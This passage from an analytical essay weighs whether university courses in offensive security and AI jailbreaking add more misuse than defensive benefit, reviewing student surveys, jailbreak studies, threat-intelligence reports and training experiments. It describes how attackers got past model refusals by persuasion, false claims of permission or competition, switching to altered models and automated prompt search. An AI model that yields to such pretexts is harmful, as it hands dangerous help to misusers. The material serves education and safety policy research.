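Trabelsi and McCoey still recommended the labs. They advised universities to combine attack and defence exercises with lectures, and proposed steps to reduce both misconduct and the institution's liability. A later chapter by Trabelsi, McCoey and Wang in *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills* repeats the finding of high risk and the recommendation, and puts more weight on teaching ethical practice. Favouring the labs despite a high risk is reasonable if most of the misbehaviour is minor and the training is valuable. However, the logs and surveys of misbehaviour can support only the finding of high risk. Hartley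 says most educators conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, but they are also judging their own profession.

The logs come close to measuring how much misuse the labs added, because the quieter periods between labs suggest what students would have done without them. But they record attempts instead of harm, and only on one network. Neither the logs nor the surveys cover students after graduation, when they would have had more freedom and perhaps more to gain, or include a comparison group of similar people who never took the course. Some of the 85 per cent might have found the same tools online and tried them without the course.

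Students on an AI course probably feel the same temptation. Someone who has just made a small model print a forbidden code in class will wonder whether the trick works on a commercial chatbot. Trying it would usually do less harm than attacking an email server, since the student would be using their own account and nobody else would lose service.

Misuse of these techniques would also be much harder for the university to detect. Trabelsi could see the attacks because they crossed the university's network. A university can't see jailbreaks on a hosted model or steering on a student's own computer this way, so an AI course may have no known incidents only because it has no way of learning about them.

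### What students say they might do

Alashwali asked students about their future intentions instead of their past behaviour. The 39 women in the study were taking a compulsory security course at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Each group chose an attack from a list of eight, such as cracking a wireless network or tricking people into giving up information, and nearly all carried out at least one example of it. The students signed a pledge to follow the safety rules and heard a short presentation on the country's cybercrime law.

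At the end of the course, students answered an anonymous survey. One statement in it was that they might use their new skills against real systems in a way that caused others damage or loss, such as stealing money or passwords.

| Answer | Students |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 3 |
| Agree | 2 |
| Neutral | 4 |
| Disagree | 6 |
| Strongly disagree | 24 |

Alashwali emphasises the 30 who disagreed. The five who agreed are at least as interesting, because they did so despite having just signed a pledge and learned about the law. They are 13 per cent of the class, but with such a small sample, the true share among similar students could be anywhere from about 6 to 27 per cent. Saying that one "may" do something is also very different from doing it, and some students may have misread the statement or ticked a box as a joke. Others may have intended misuse but denied it, even though the form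 was anonymous, because their teacher handed it out.

This result is consistent with Trabelsi's much higher figures. Alashwali asked about causing damage or loss, while Trabelsi's 85 per cent figure covers any repetition of the lab elsewhere. A student who had probed the university's email server out of curiosity could truthfully admit to repeating the lab and deny causing any damage or loss.

The survey also asked students what would stop them from attacking real systems, and 38 answered. Thirty-five chose religion, 31 ethics, 22 the lack of an incentive and 18 fear of the law. One said nothing could stop her. Students could choose several reasons, so these numbers do not show which mattered most to each student. More than half chose the lack of an incentive, which is worrying because incentives can change. A student with no reason to steal passwords at 21 may have debts or a grudge against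 an employer at 30.

Alashwali warns that the results may not apply elsewhere. All the students were women, and studies of ordinary crime generally find that women commit less of it. They had also all studied Islam throughout their schooling. Religion, the most common reason for restraint, would be a weaker reason at a university where it matters less to students, and it is hard to know what would replace it.

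In response to a question about learning, 20 of the 39 students said that carrying out an attack was easier than they had expected, while 14 disagreed. A course can therefore change what students believe they can do, as well as what they know. This could make them more careful defenders, but it could also remove a hesitation that had kept some of them from trying an attack.

### How students drift into computer crime

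Technical skill may not determine whether a student commits a crime. In *The "Ethics" of Teaching Ethical Hacking*, Pike (2013) looked for ways to keep students out of trouble and found them mainly in the students' social lives. Pike also separates two risks that people in the Calgary dispute treated as one. A student may harm society, and a course may harm the student by drawing them into illegal acts whose consequences they do not understand.

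Pike cites a 2007 study by Young, Zhang and Prybutok, which found that hackers, whether or not they broke the law, knew that being caught hacking illegally would seriously disrupt their lives. College students lacked this understanding. This fits the Saudi survey, in which fewer than half the students named the law as a reason for restraint, even after a presentation about it. It also fits the behaviour Trabelsi observed. Students who think of an attack on the email server as extra practice may never consider that it could be a crime.

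Pike then interviewed 206 people at three security conferences in the southwestern United States. All of them thought that universities should teach ethical hacking, as would be expected from people who work in security. At least 80 people recommended each of four ways to help students stick to ethical rules: a supportive social group, competitions, recognition for achievement and steadily harder challenges.

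Pike draws on these answers and earlier research to explain how students turn to illegal hacking. People tend to accept their group's view of what is allowed, so a student whose friends consider illegal hacking acceptable is more likely to try it. Hackers also want recognition, and those who cannot earn it legally may seek it illegally. A skilled student with nothing difficult to do may also hack illegally for the challenge.

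This is plausible, but Pike did not test it. The interviewees gave advice about students but did not describe how particular offenders had started. Fewer than 15 per cent of the interviewees called themselves hackers. Pike acknowledges that conference talks on competitions and mutual support may have put those ideas in their minds. Pike says expulsions and convictions of students for hacking were rising, but does not say how many of those students had taken a hacking course.

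On this account, a course could push a student towards illegal hacking or away from it. It can offer respectable friends and legal ways to test and show off hacking skills. But if 85 per cent of a class repeat an attack outside the laboratory and talk about it, a hesitant student may conclude that this is what security students do. A teacher who ignores the behaviour makes it look acceptable.

The effect probably also depends on why a student wants to learn. Hartley describes research by Floyd, Harrington and Hivale that divides hackers into two types. Some hack out of curiosity and for the thrill, and the researchers thought they would make good ethical hackers. Others were already inclined towards crime and later turned to computers to help them commit it. A course could give the first type a legal outlet at the age when they most need one, but it would mostly give the second type better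 tools.

If Pike is right about recognition, the anti-virus companies that refused to hire Calgary's graduates chose a risky way to discourage the course. Their policy would have closed off some of the most obvious legal jobs to people who already knew how to write viruses.

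## How much a course adds to what a misuser could already do

Some of the students who attacked the network at Trabelsi's university might have done so even without the course, so a fair judgement of a course counts only its added misuse, the harm students would not have caused otherwise. A course can change added misuse by making students more or less willing to misuse a skill, or by making those who do misuse it more capable.

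### Willingness and ability

Suppose N students take a course. Let q be the chance that any one of them misuses the skill, and let H be the average harm that each misuser causes. A 0 after the letter marks the value without the course, and a 1 marks the value with it. Then:

Added misuse = N(q1·H1 − q0·H0) = N[(q1 − q0)H0 + q1(H1 − H0)]

Adding and subtracting q1·H0 inside the brackets gives the longer version. The willingness term, (q1 − q0)H0, covers the change in how many students misuse the skill, and the ability term, q1(H1 − H0), covers the change in how much harm each of them does.

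The true values for AI courses are unknown, so the numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 students, 1 per cent would misuse the skill without the course (q0 = 0.010), and each would cause 10 units of harm (H0 = 10), making 100 units in all. The course makes each misuser 10 per cent more harmful (H1 = 11). The result then depends on what it does to willingness:

| Chance of misuse after the course, q1 | Willingness term × N | Ability term × N | Added misuse |
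|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | +20 | +12 | +32 |
| 0.010 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 0.008 | −20 | +8 | −12 |

In the last row, ethics teaching dissuades two of the ten would-be misusers, so the course reduces total harm even though it makes the other eight more dangerous. It would break even if it dissuaded one in eleven. If the course doubled the harm each misuser could do, it would need to dissuade half of them, which would be hard to do with a few lectures on ethics.

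The formula uses averages, which can mislead. The two extra misusers in the top row may be curious students who do far less harm than the ten who would have misused the skill anyway. If those ten cause 11 units each and the extra two cause 1 unit each, the total is 112 and the added misuse is 12, not 32. Judging by the logs of student attacks on Trabelsi's network, a course can raise q, but perhaps mostly by adding curious students of this kind.

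### What people can do without a course

How much ability a course adds depends on how far its students could have got alone, and with many models they could have got quite far. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three hosted models (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for help in making six regulated substances. Half the prompts used one of seven well-known principles of persuasion, such as deference to experts, and the other half were similar but used none. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised the rate of compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. All seven principles had an effect, and none takes special expertise to use. "People can jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques," Lennart Meincke said in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion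 can bypass AI safeguards* (July 2026).

These rates do not mean that hosted models comply with a third of all dangerous requests, because the researchers deliberately chose substances that the models sometimes refused to discuss and sometimes helped with. They also tested smaller, cheaper models instead of each company's strongest. Newer models may also resist persuasion better. In a preliminary study of an older model, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4 to 72.1 per cent, though an easier request may explain part of that larger effect.

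Meincke and colleagues did not compare trained attackers with untrained ones, so their results do not show how much a course would add. They do suggest a limit, because someone who already succeeds half the time can at most double their success rate. A misuser can also try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once about 89 per cent of the time without persuasion and 97 per cent of the time with it, which is about half the gap for a single attempt. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that refuses to discuss a particular substance will probably keep refusing.

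People can also buy jailbreaking lessons. David McCarthy's *AI Jailbreaking for Beginners*, a course on the teaching platform Maven, is open to people who have never used a language model. McCarthy used to lead the moderators of a Reddit forum on jailbreaking ChatGPT. The course includes live teaching, time for questions and a practice model that gets harder to break as the student improves. People who would rather avoid refusals altogether can use a model that has already been altered to refuse less. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind, and 8,164 repackaged copies, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

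But getting an answer from a model is only part of doing harm. Scale Labs and outside researchers reported that refusals did not meaningfully limit non-experts' access to most of the relevant information when they used models for difficult biology tasks on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by contrast, describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted physical laboratory tasks related to making viruses. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of those with language models and 6.6 per cent of those with just the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain.

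The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and today's models may be better at teaching laboratory work. But a jailbreaking lesson would not have given the participants the laboratory skills they lacked. Acting on a model's answer is much easier in computer crime, because the model can write the attack code and sometimes run it. A jailbreaking course therefore probably helps a would-be hacker more than someone attempting biological misuse.

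### "It is all online anyway"

Defenders of these courses often argue that students could find everything online. This is a good argument about determined misusers. Someone determined to get harmful help from a model can read forums, pay for lessons, download an altered model or just keep asking. Cancelling a university course would barely slow this person down.

The argument that the material is already free online is weaker for students who would never have looked for it. A student who takes a security course for the credits and gets curious afterwards only needed someone to point out the material. Its availability online doesn't lower this student's q1, so the argument applies to ability but not to willingness.

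Even in terms of ability, a course offers more than a list of links. Much of what people post about jailbreaking is out of date, and a beginner cannot easily tell which posts are still useful. A teacher selects those posts, puts them in a sensible order and corrects mistakes. Someone working alone might give up at the first error message. Beginners could read the forum for free, so anyone who pays for McCarthy's course presumably expects the teaching to be worth something.

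A course may also teach methods that outlast any particular fix. A developer can block a prompt soon after it becomes public, but it is much harder to stop people who know how to search for new ones. Princeton's students learn to run an automated search on one model and try the result on another. In September 2026, a guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described this kind of transfer, in which jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models then worked on leading systems. A university concerned about lasting misuse should perhaps worry less about showing students last year's famous prompts than about teaching them to automate the search.

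A university could measure how much ability its teaching adds. It could give half of a class the taught module and the other half the same number of hours with free online material, then ask everyone to extract a harmless password from a system they had not seen before. If both halves did equally well, that would support the argument that the course adds no ability beyond what students could gain from material already online. If the taught half did much better, that would be good evidence both that the module works and that it makes students more capable attackers.

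### What known misusers relied on

Most of the misuse cases that AI developers and security companies investigate involve much simpler methods than formal training in jailbreaking would teach. If such training were an important route to misuse, we might expect to see it in these cases. Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026) examined prompt logs that attackers had left behind by mistake and found no sophisticated tricks for getting past safeguards. Most of the time, an attacker simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. One attacker who met a refusal switched to an altered model, which carried out the request. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers ranged across all skill levels and mostly used closed models.

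In November 2025, Google reported similar behaviour by misusers who had posed as students and researchers to get restricted information. In one case, its Gemini model refused to help an attacker find weaknesses in a compromised system. After that one refusal, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, a technique that a course might spend an hour teaching. The attacker got useful help and relied on the same story for several weeks.

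The formula also leaves out the harm that misusers could do by posing as students. As more universities assign jailbreaking as homework, claiming to be a student doing homework becomes more believable, and providers find it harder to refuse misusers without also refusing real students. This would be a reason to keep coursework off hosted models even if every student were trustworthy.

The largest count comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67 per cent) had used Anthropic's Claude models to develop malware. The share that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that year to 56 per cent in the second, although they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of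 the increase.

Guru and colleagues also found that technical skill was a poor guide to how dangerous an account was. Its correlation with the rest of Anthropic's risk score was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. That score combines an attacker's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Cisco Talos looked instead at how well attackers' tools worked, and concluded that attackers' existing skill largely decided what they could achieve with AI. Both findings can be true, because a novice can get a worrying amount of help from a model and still end up with a program that keeps breaking.

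In both cases the skill was general technical ability, not jailbreaking. Guru and colleagues thought the most dangerous users stood out by how they connected a model to other tools so that it could carry out an attack largely by itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) likewise described attackers moving beyond basic prompting to groups of AI agents that work autonomously. This is further reason to worry more about the part of Portland State's course on exploiting flaws in code than about the part on jailbreaks.

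### Students among the attackers

At least one serious case involved university students. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted roughly fifty organisations and broke into several. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive cyber operations.

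Anthropic describes an ordinary computing degree and some work experience, but does not mention any course in jailbreaking. The two students' other abilities would have been useful in almost any technical job. The case shows that capable students can do serious harm while still at university. One of the two had good prospects in the security industry and took part anyway, which complicates the idea that a legitimate career keeps people out of trouble.

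Other attackers in Anthropic's account stole their access to models. One activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a hosted model. The keys also helped hide the activist, because the traffic appeared to come from their rightful owners. University exercises in jailbreaking don't teach students to steal keys or hide behind them.

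All these cases involve people who got caught. Talos could study only attackers careless enough to expose their logs. Well-trained misusers may leave fewer traces, or use open-weight models that no developer monitors. Anthropic also says that its case studies "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. The reports therefore probably make misusers look less skilled at evading safeguards than they are, though it is hard to say by how much.

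Finding no graduates of jailbreaking courses would also not be very reassuring, because so few people have taken one. If one in 10,000 potential misusers had taken a course, and it made them ten times as likely to be behind one of Anthropic's 832 accounts, we would still expect fewer than one graduate in the whole set, with about a 43 per cent chance of none. Investigators also rarely know an attacker's education. These reports are good evidence that misusers can manage without a course, but they don't show whether a course would have made them more dangerous.

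### Why steering probably adds less

Jailbreaking requires only a chat window, while steering requires some programming skill, suitable hardware and access to a model's weights. A graduate who wants to use steering for harm must therefore use an open-weight model, which is weaker than the leading hosted models but easier to alter.

Such a graduate would also gain little, because other people have already altered open-weight models to refuse less, and anyone can download these versions without knowing anything about activations. H0 already includes the harm a person could do with a ready-made altered model, so learning to steer adds only the further harm that a custom version makes possible, which is probably close to nothing for most misusers.

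The exception is a graduate who releases an altered model for others to use. If the model is new and more capable, the release could help many people who lack the skill to alter it themselves. Universities that teach steering should therefore worry more about what students publish than about what they do with their own copies of a model.

### The newest hosted models

The argument that a course adds little depends on models being fairly easy to break, and the strongest hosted models no longer are. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of the four leading models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

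In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cisco had found a similarly wide spread among 15 hosted models from five companies. When attackers could continue a conversation over several messages, their success rate ranged from 7.9 per cent to 88.3 per cent, depending on the model. The risk therefore can't be judged for hosted models as a group, because an exercise may add almost nothing to what a person can do with one company's model but a good deal with another's.

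Experts also need longer than they used to. Xander Davies leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. His *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The team still got past every system it tested, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT.

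Training could make a large difference when a model takes experts six hours to break, because most untrained people would give up and the prompts they found online would mostly fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success for an untrained person and a 1 per cent chance for a trained one. After five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 0.5 per cent for the untrained person and 4.9 per cent for the trained person. Persistence would therefore barely narrow the gap, and training would still multiply the chance of success almost tenfold.

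A short course would probably not give students that advantage. Davies's team are specialists who do this work full time, while a typical student spends two weeks running known attacks on a small model. This suggests that introductory courses add little, because a misuser needs no training to attack a weak model and much more than a short course to attack a strong one. Advanced teaching, such as a year-long project in which a student develops new attacks on leading models, would add more. Few students do such work, which makes it easier to supervise, but each of them could do more harm.

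Misusers can also avoid the strongest models. A criminal who wants ordinary malware has no reason to spend days jailbreaking a well-defended model if a less protected one will write it. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and attributes this partly to their safeguards, but attackers may also have found that weaker models were good enough. Skill at jailbreaking the strongest models adds to misuse mainly when other models can't do the task. The number of such tasks shrinks as open-weight models catch up, and grows again each time a developer releases a much more capable model.

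## Does learning to attack make better defenders?

A course that adds even a little misuse needs an offsetting benefit, and supporters usually say that benefit is better defenders. Gröbert and colleagues wrote in 2009 that this claim still lacked empirical proof. However, RWTH Aachen University, one of the two universities whose courses they described, had hosted an experiment on it two years earlier.

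### A randomised experiment

Martin Mink, a doctoral student at the University of Mannheim, wanted to know whether students who practise attacks understand security better than students who practise defence. In March 2007, he and the other organisers offered a three-day security course at Aachen. More than 100 people from across Germany applied for at most 48 places. The organisers gave priority to people whose course they had cancelled the year before, took only students aged 30 or under, and tried to admit equal numbers of students with little and with much prior knowledge. They separated these two groups by a score of 20 on a 41-point written test.

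Students in each group were then randomly assigned to an offensive or a defensive course. They did not know that they were in a study or that a second kind of course existed, so those most interested in hacking could not all choose the offensive one. About 40 people took part.

Both courses had the same lectures but different practical work. In the session on Unix operating systems, for example, offensive students practised removing the traces of a break-in, while defensive students practised looking for them. In the software session, offensive students exploited faults in programs, while defensive students read the code and corrected it.

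At the end, each student played the role of a company's new administrator and had 50 minutes to secure a Linux computer. The organisers had planted 12 flaws, such as weak passwords and hidden malware, and added three configuration tasks. Each was worth one point, with half a point for a partial solution. One flaw was a decoy, a harmless file that a scanning program would report as malware, which tested whether students checked the program's output.

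Students in the offensive course averaged 6.11 out of 15, and those in the defensive course 5.70. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.529). If the type of course made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 53 per cent of the time, and researchers usually require a figure below 5 per cent.

| Course and prior knowledge | Securing the computer (of 15) | Written test before (of 41) | Written test after (of 41) |
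|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive, little | 5.45 | 14.0 | 23.1 |
| Defensive, much | 5.96 | 25.8 | 27.8 |
| Offensive, little | 5.41 | 13.2 | 26.0 |
| Offensive, much | 6.82 | 26.0 | 30.4 |

Nearly all of the gap came from students who already knew a lot about security. People may learn more from attacking once they know some security, but chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about half the time (p = 0.489).

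The experiment was too small to rule out a useful difference between the two courses. Given the uncertainty in the two averages, the offensive course could have been about one point worse or nearly two points better. Knowing more about security surely helps people secure a computer, but the experiment could not confirm even this. Students with more prior knowledge scored 6.39 on the practical test and those with less scored 5.43, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.145).

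Students on the offensive course had a clearer advantage on the written test, gaining 8.6 points on average compared with 5.6 for the defensive students. Mink did not check whether this difference was statistically significant. Several questions were about attacks, such as how an attacker floods a computer with connections, so the offensive students may have done better partly because they had just practised what was being tested. The gap was small when students had to secure the computer, which was much closer to a defender's work.

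### Two courses that were too alike

The biggest weakness of the experiment is that the defensive students also learned to attack. Students in both courses used a password cracker, captured network traffic and installed a rootkit, which is malware that hides an intruder's presence. Mink could not devise an offensive exercise on firewalls or a sensible defensive one on web security, so both courses did the same work in those sessions. Administrators use many of the same tools as attackers, which made the two kinds of teaching hard to separate. The experiment therefore compared students who had some practice at attacking with students who had more, which could have hidden much of any real benefit.

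Other problems favoured the offensive course. The defensive course ran first, and its computers crashed and ran short of disk space. The delays shortened some exercises and left less time to discuss the solutions. When the offensive course ran a week later, the organisers knew how to avoid the worst of these problems and, by their own account, lectured better. They had expected the offensive course to do better, which may have affected their teaching, although each lecturer taught the same sessions in both courses. It is unclear whether these advantages outweighed the effect of the overlap.

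The two groups also searched the computer in different orders. Defensive students tended to check passwords and network services early, while offensive students more often began with malware. The offensive students were also more likely to notice that a program was secretly recording network traffic. Mink suspected that they had a better sense of which threats were serious. The defensive students had done exercises in finding both rootkits and programs of this kind, so lack of practice doesn't explain the difference. This offers some support for the idea that attacking teaches people where to look. But Mink did not test whether the difference in order could be due to chance, and a good administrator would eventually have to check passwords as well as malware.

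Mink repeated the experiment in early 2008, at Mannheim and again at Aachen, with a clearer difference between the courses. This time only the offensive students used password crackers, while the defensive students spent more time on rules for choosing passwords. The organisers also sent out a questionnaire some weeks later, promising chocolate, and nearly everyone answered it. In 2010, Mink and a co-author, Greifeneder, reported that the results tended to favour the offensive approach.

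Companies that sell training have been less cautious. Security Journey's *why an offensive approach to security training is effective* says the Mannheim research "shows this is the case", because the offensive students found more vulnerabilities and scored higher. The averages did favor the offensive students, but in 2007 their lead on the practical test was less than half a point out of 15.

A convincing experiment would need many more students. If scores varied as much as they did at Aachen, researchers would need about 430 students in each course for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.41 points, or about 70 in each for a difference of one point. No single AI course is likely to have that many, and Wilson's module had only 16 students. Several universities would have to run the same two courses and combine their results.

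### What each kind of course covers

Kranch (2019), in *Why You Should Start with the Offense*, instead compared what the two kinds of teaching cover. Kranch, who taught at the United States Military Academy, started with 135 core concepts from established guides to what security students should know, then left out 19, such as communication skills and law, that could go into any course. Kranch checked textbooks, course websites, syllabuses and lab manuals to see which of the other 116 each kind covered.

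| Where students meet the concept | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Both approaches | 97 |
| Offensive teaching only | 6 |
| Defensive teaching only | 13 |

The large overlap undermines both the claim that students must attack systems to learn the basics of security and the claim that students who attack systems learn nothing else. But coverage doesn't measure depth, since a concept counts whether a course spends a month on it or ten minutes. Kranch judged that offensive teaching covered 32 of the concepts in more depth and defensive teaching 13. If each approach gets credit only for the concepts it covers at least as well as the other, offensive teaching leads 90 to 78.

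All these figures are one person's judgement of course materials. Kranch reports no student scores, and a syllabus can list a concept that many students fail to understand. Kranch also left out a textbook because its labs mix attack and defence, which made the comparison cleaner but less relevant to teachers who use both.

Only 19 concepts are covered by one approach and not the other, but they are important. The six offensive ones include penetration testing and devising an attack that analysts cannot identify. The 13 defensive ones include planning security, investigating an incident, auditing and recovering after a breach. A hospital whose network is down needs someone who can restore it, and a graduate who has only practised attacks may not know how. Most jailbreaking exercises stop once the attack has worked, so their students could have the same gap.

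### Attacking, or playing a game

Because the two approaches teach such similar material, Kranch argues for offence on the grounds that it motivates students. Security changes quickly, so graduates have to keep learning, and Kranch argues that attacking makes them want to. Attackers expect to fail many times and enjoy eventually succeeding, whereas defenders see nothing happen when they do everything right and feel defeated when someone gets in.

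Kranch's evidence comes largely from student competitions. In some defensive contests, students protect a network against professional attackers. At the 2017 final of one American contest, every team had at least two of its twelve services fail, and one team lost all twelve. That year, Kranch's own undergraduates entered a contest in which teams both attack and defend. They did not come close to winning, but they broke into some of the weaker teams' systems and were proud of what they had done.

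This comparison mixes the effect of attacking or defending with the effect of the opponents' skill. The defenders faced professionals, while Kranch's students could choose to attack weaker teams. Students who had to attack a network run by professionals would probably be just as discouraged. An organiser could make defence more rewarding by starting with clumsy attackers and gradually making them more skilled.

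The motivation may also come from the game format. *Security Education in Higher Education through AI-Powered Gamification* (2026) cites research in which students in gamified security labs were more motivated and learned more than students taught traditionally. Defensive exercises can also have points, levels and a scoreboard. Researchers would have to compare an offensive game with a defensive game of similar difficulty to find out whether attacking itself motivates students.

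A course at Université Paris-Dauphine has the same problem. *Learning to Hack, Playing to Learn* (Arduin and Costé, 2026) describes how about 50 students a year hunt for parts of their final exam, which the teachers have hidden around the university. Each group receives a locked laptop and has to get into it to find clues that lead to offices and lecture rooms. Some groups have to talk staff into opening a door. The staff agree beforehand to take part but do not know the details.

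Arduin and Costé observed more involvement, self-esteem and enthusiasm among their students. But the students were trying to get part of the exam in advance, and most students would be enthusiastic about that whatever the task. The teachers collected only written comments, which they say do not allow statistical analysis, and had no comparison group. The students had also taken tutorials on either outside attackers or threats from an organisation's own staff, so any benefit may have come from those instead. The study shows that a course like this can be popular, but that is weak evidence that it improves students' skills.

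Kranch's boldest claim is that only offensive teaching develops the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail. Practice at breaking things plausibly encourages this habit, but students who review code for faults, as Aachen's defensive students did, also have to imagine what could go wrong. Researchers could test the claim by looking at what students build. *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (2015) examined students' ability to write both attacking and defensive programs, which is a more direct measure than enthusiasm.

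Studies of security training in general do not answer the question either. *An exploratory study of mode efficacy in cybersecurity training* reports that few studies have systematically tested different training methods, and that those that have produced inconsistent findings.

### An hour as an attacker

Attacking might make people more careful, even if it does not make them more skilled at defence. *Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial Mindset*, a 2023 study from the IT University of Copenhagen by Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues, tested this on 34 office workers with no background in computing. The participants followed a step-by-step guide to breaking into a fictional company. They entered through software the company had failed to update, found some old passwords, and used the pattern in them to guess a current one. The whole study took a median of 54 minutes.

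Participants answered the same questions before and after, on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the average scores on four of the measures:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to follow security rules | 6.13 | 6.44 |
| Belief that precautions work | 5.67 | 6.01 |
| Concern about a breach | 5.39 | 5.87 |
| Expected severity of a breach | 4.67 | 5.98 |

The researchers had predicted the first three changes, and all three were statistically significant (p < 0.005). The training seems to have raised fear more than good intentions, though intentions were already high and had little room to rise. Some participants were shocked at how easy the attack was. About a third said their view of security had changed little or not at all.

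The study had no control group, so an hour with a good video about passwords might have worked just as well. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, who may have wanted to be encouraging. Dalgaard and colleagues call for a larger, controlled study that measures what people do instead of what they say.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which employees received training about phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up information) during their ordinary work over several weeks. They became better at spotting and avoiding such messages than untrained colleagues. A university could run a similar test on its graduates by comparing the faults in software they write a year later.

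The Copenhagen result has limited relevance to AI courses. Many people will use chatbots at work without ever having to secure one. An hour spent tricking a harmless chatbot would not make them security specialists, but it might teach them not to give a real one confidential documents. It would also take much less skill, and create less risk, than a course in automated attacks.

### From computers to language models

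Unlike a student at Aachen who found a weak password and could change it, a student who jailbreaks a hosted model cannot repair it. Only the developer can retrain the model or alter the filters around it, but the student can share the attack with the developer.

For a future red teamer, practice at attacking is training for the job, but it is unclear how much formal teaching the job requires. Many of the players whose attacks Pfister and colleagues collected had probably never taken a course, yet their attacks helped the researchers compare defences. To be worthwhile, a course has to produce people who find weaknesses that a crowd of amateurs would miss.

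Specialists probably do find weaknesses in AI systems. Davies's team at the UK's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested, although over time some models took much longer to break. We would expect this if developers learned from each attack, but it doesn't prove that they did, because they were also improving their models in other ways.

Most graduates who defend AI systems will build or run applications around somebody else's model, and much of their protection will be ordinary code that limits what the application can do. Portland State's database exercise teaches this well. Students attack a weak agent and then see the same attacks fail against a restricted one, which shows them why the restriction is necessary. But they might learn as much by watching a teacher carry out the attack and using the time saved to build restrictions of their own.

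An AI version of Mink's experiment could usefully compare two groups of students. One group would invent its own attacks on a practice chatbot, while the other would spend the same hours building defences against a set of known attacks it was given. Both groups would then secure an unfamiliar application, which the teachers would test with attacks neither group had seen. Teachers should also deduct points when the application refuses ordinary requests, because otherwise a student could score well by blocking everything.

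The offensive group might do better because its members had learned to imagine attacks that were not in the collection. If so, its advantage should be larger against new attacks than familiar ones, and the teachers could check this by testing the students on both. An advantage only on familiar attacks would suggest that the students had memorised tricks, which developers will soon block.

Such an experiment would be harder to run on steering. Administrators' tools blurred the difference between Mink's two courses, but those tools had some purely defensive alternatives. In steering, the arithmetic is the same whether a student strengthens refusal or weakens it, so a teacher can choose a protective goal for the exercise without changing what students learn to do. The argument that students must practise attacks to become good defenders therefore hardly applies to steering. They can get nearly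 all the technical practice by steering a model towards better behaviour and measuring the side effects.

### People and automated attackers

Universities might also be training people for work that software will take over. Most of the red-teaming methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed were already automated. A program can try thousands of prompts overnight and repeat them whenever the developer changes the model. A graduate who can only try well-known jailbreaks by hand will struggle to compete.

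In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), human testers found failures that automated tests had missed, so a developer who relied only on the automated tests would have overestimated its defences. But this comparison is more than a year old and AI changes quickly, so the human advantage may have shrunk.

Automation also changes which skills are worth teaching. Someone still has to decide which harms to test for, notice when a test is measuring the wrong thing, and judge whether a strange output matters. Automated attackers can have the same blind spots as their designers, just as students tend to look for the faults named in their assignment. Stanford's students practise this kind of judgement when they have to explain and defend their tests. AI systems may take over much of it as well, but for now it seems more worth teaching than a collection of prompts.

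Princeton's exercise is somewhere in between, because its students run an automated search and vary its settings. They learn how automated attacks work, which should help them interpret the results of such attacks later. But automated search is also among the skills that could most help someone misuse a model. The teaching that best prepares students for modern red teaming may therefore carry more risk than having them write clever prompts by hand.

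### Whether the graduates become defenders

Even excellent training adds nothing to defence if the graduates don't go on to work in it. The courses that SpecterOps and EDUCAUSE offer to working professionals suggest there is demand for these skills. But a team that needs them may not have the money to hire someone, and may prefer to send an experienced employee on an eight-hour course.

Kranch wrote in 2019, drawing on US labour statistics, that 85 per cent of cybersecurity positions were defensive. If AI security develops in the same way, most graduates will spend their time configuring systems, watching for attacks and dealing with the consequences. A course that spent nearly all its hours on jailbreaking would prepare them for a minority of the jobs.

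We should judge a course's benefit, like its harm, against what would have happened without it. Suppose 30 graduates of a course go into AI security, and 20 of them would have done so anyway. The course has added ten defenders, plus any improvement it made to the other 20. If employers would otherwise have filled those ten jobs with equally good people, it has added only the improvement. The benefit is largest when employers cannot find enough qualified people, and it shrinks as more universities offer the same training.

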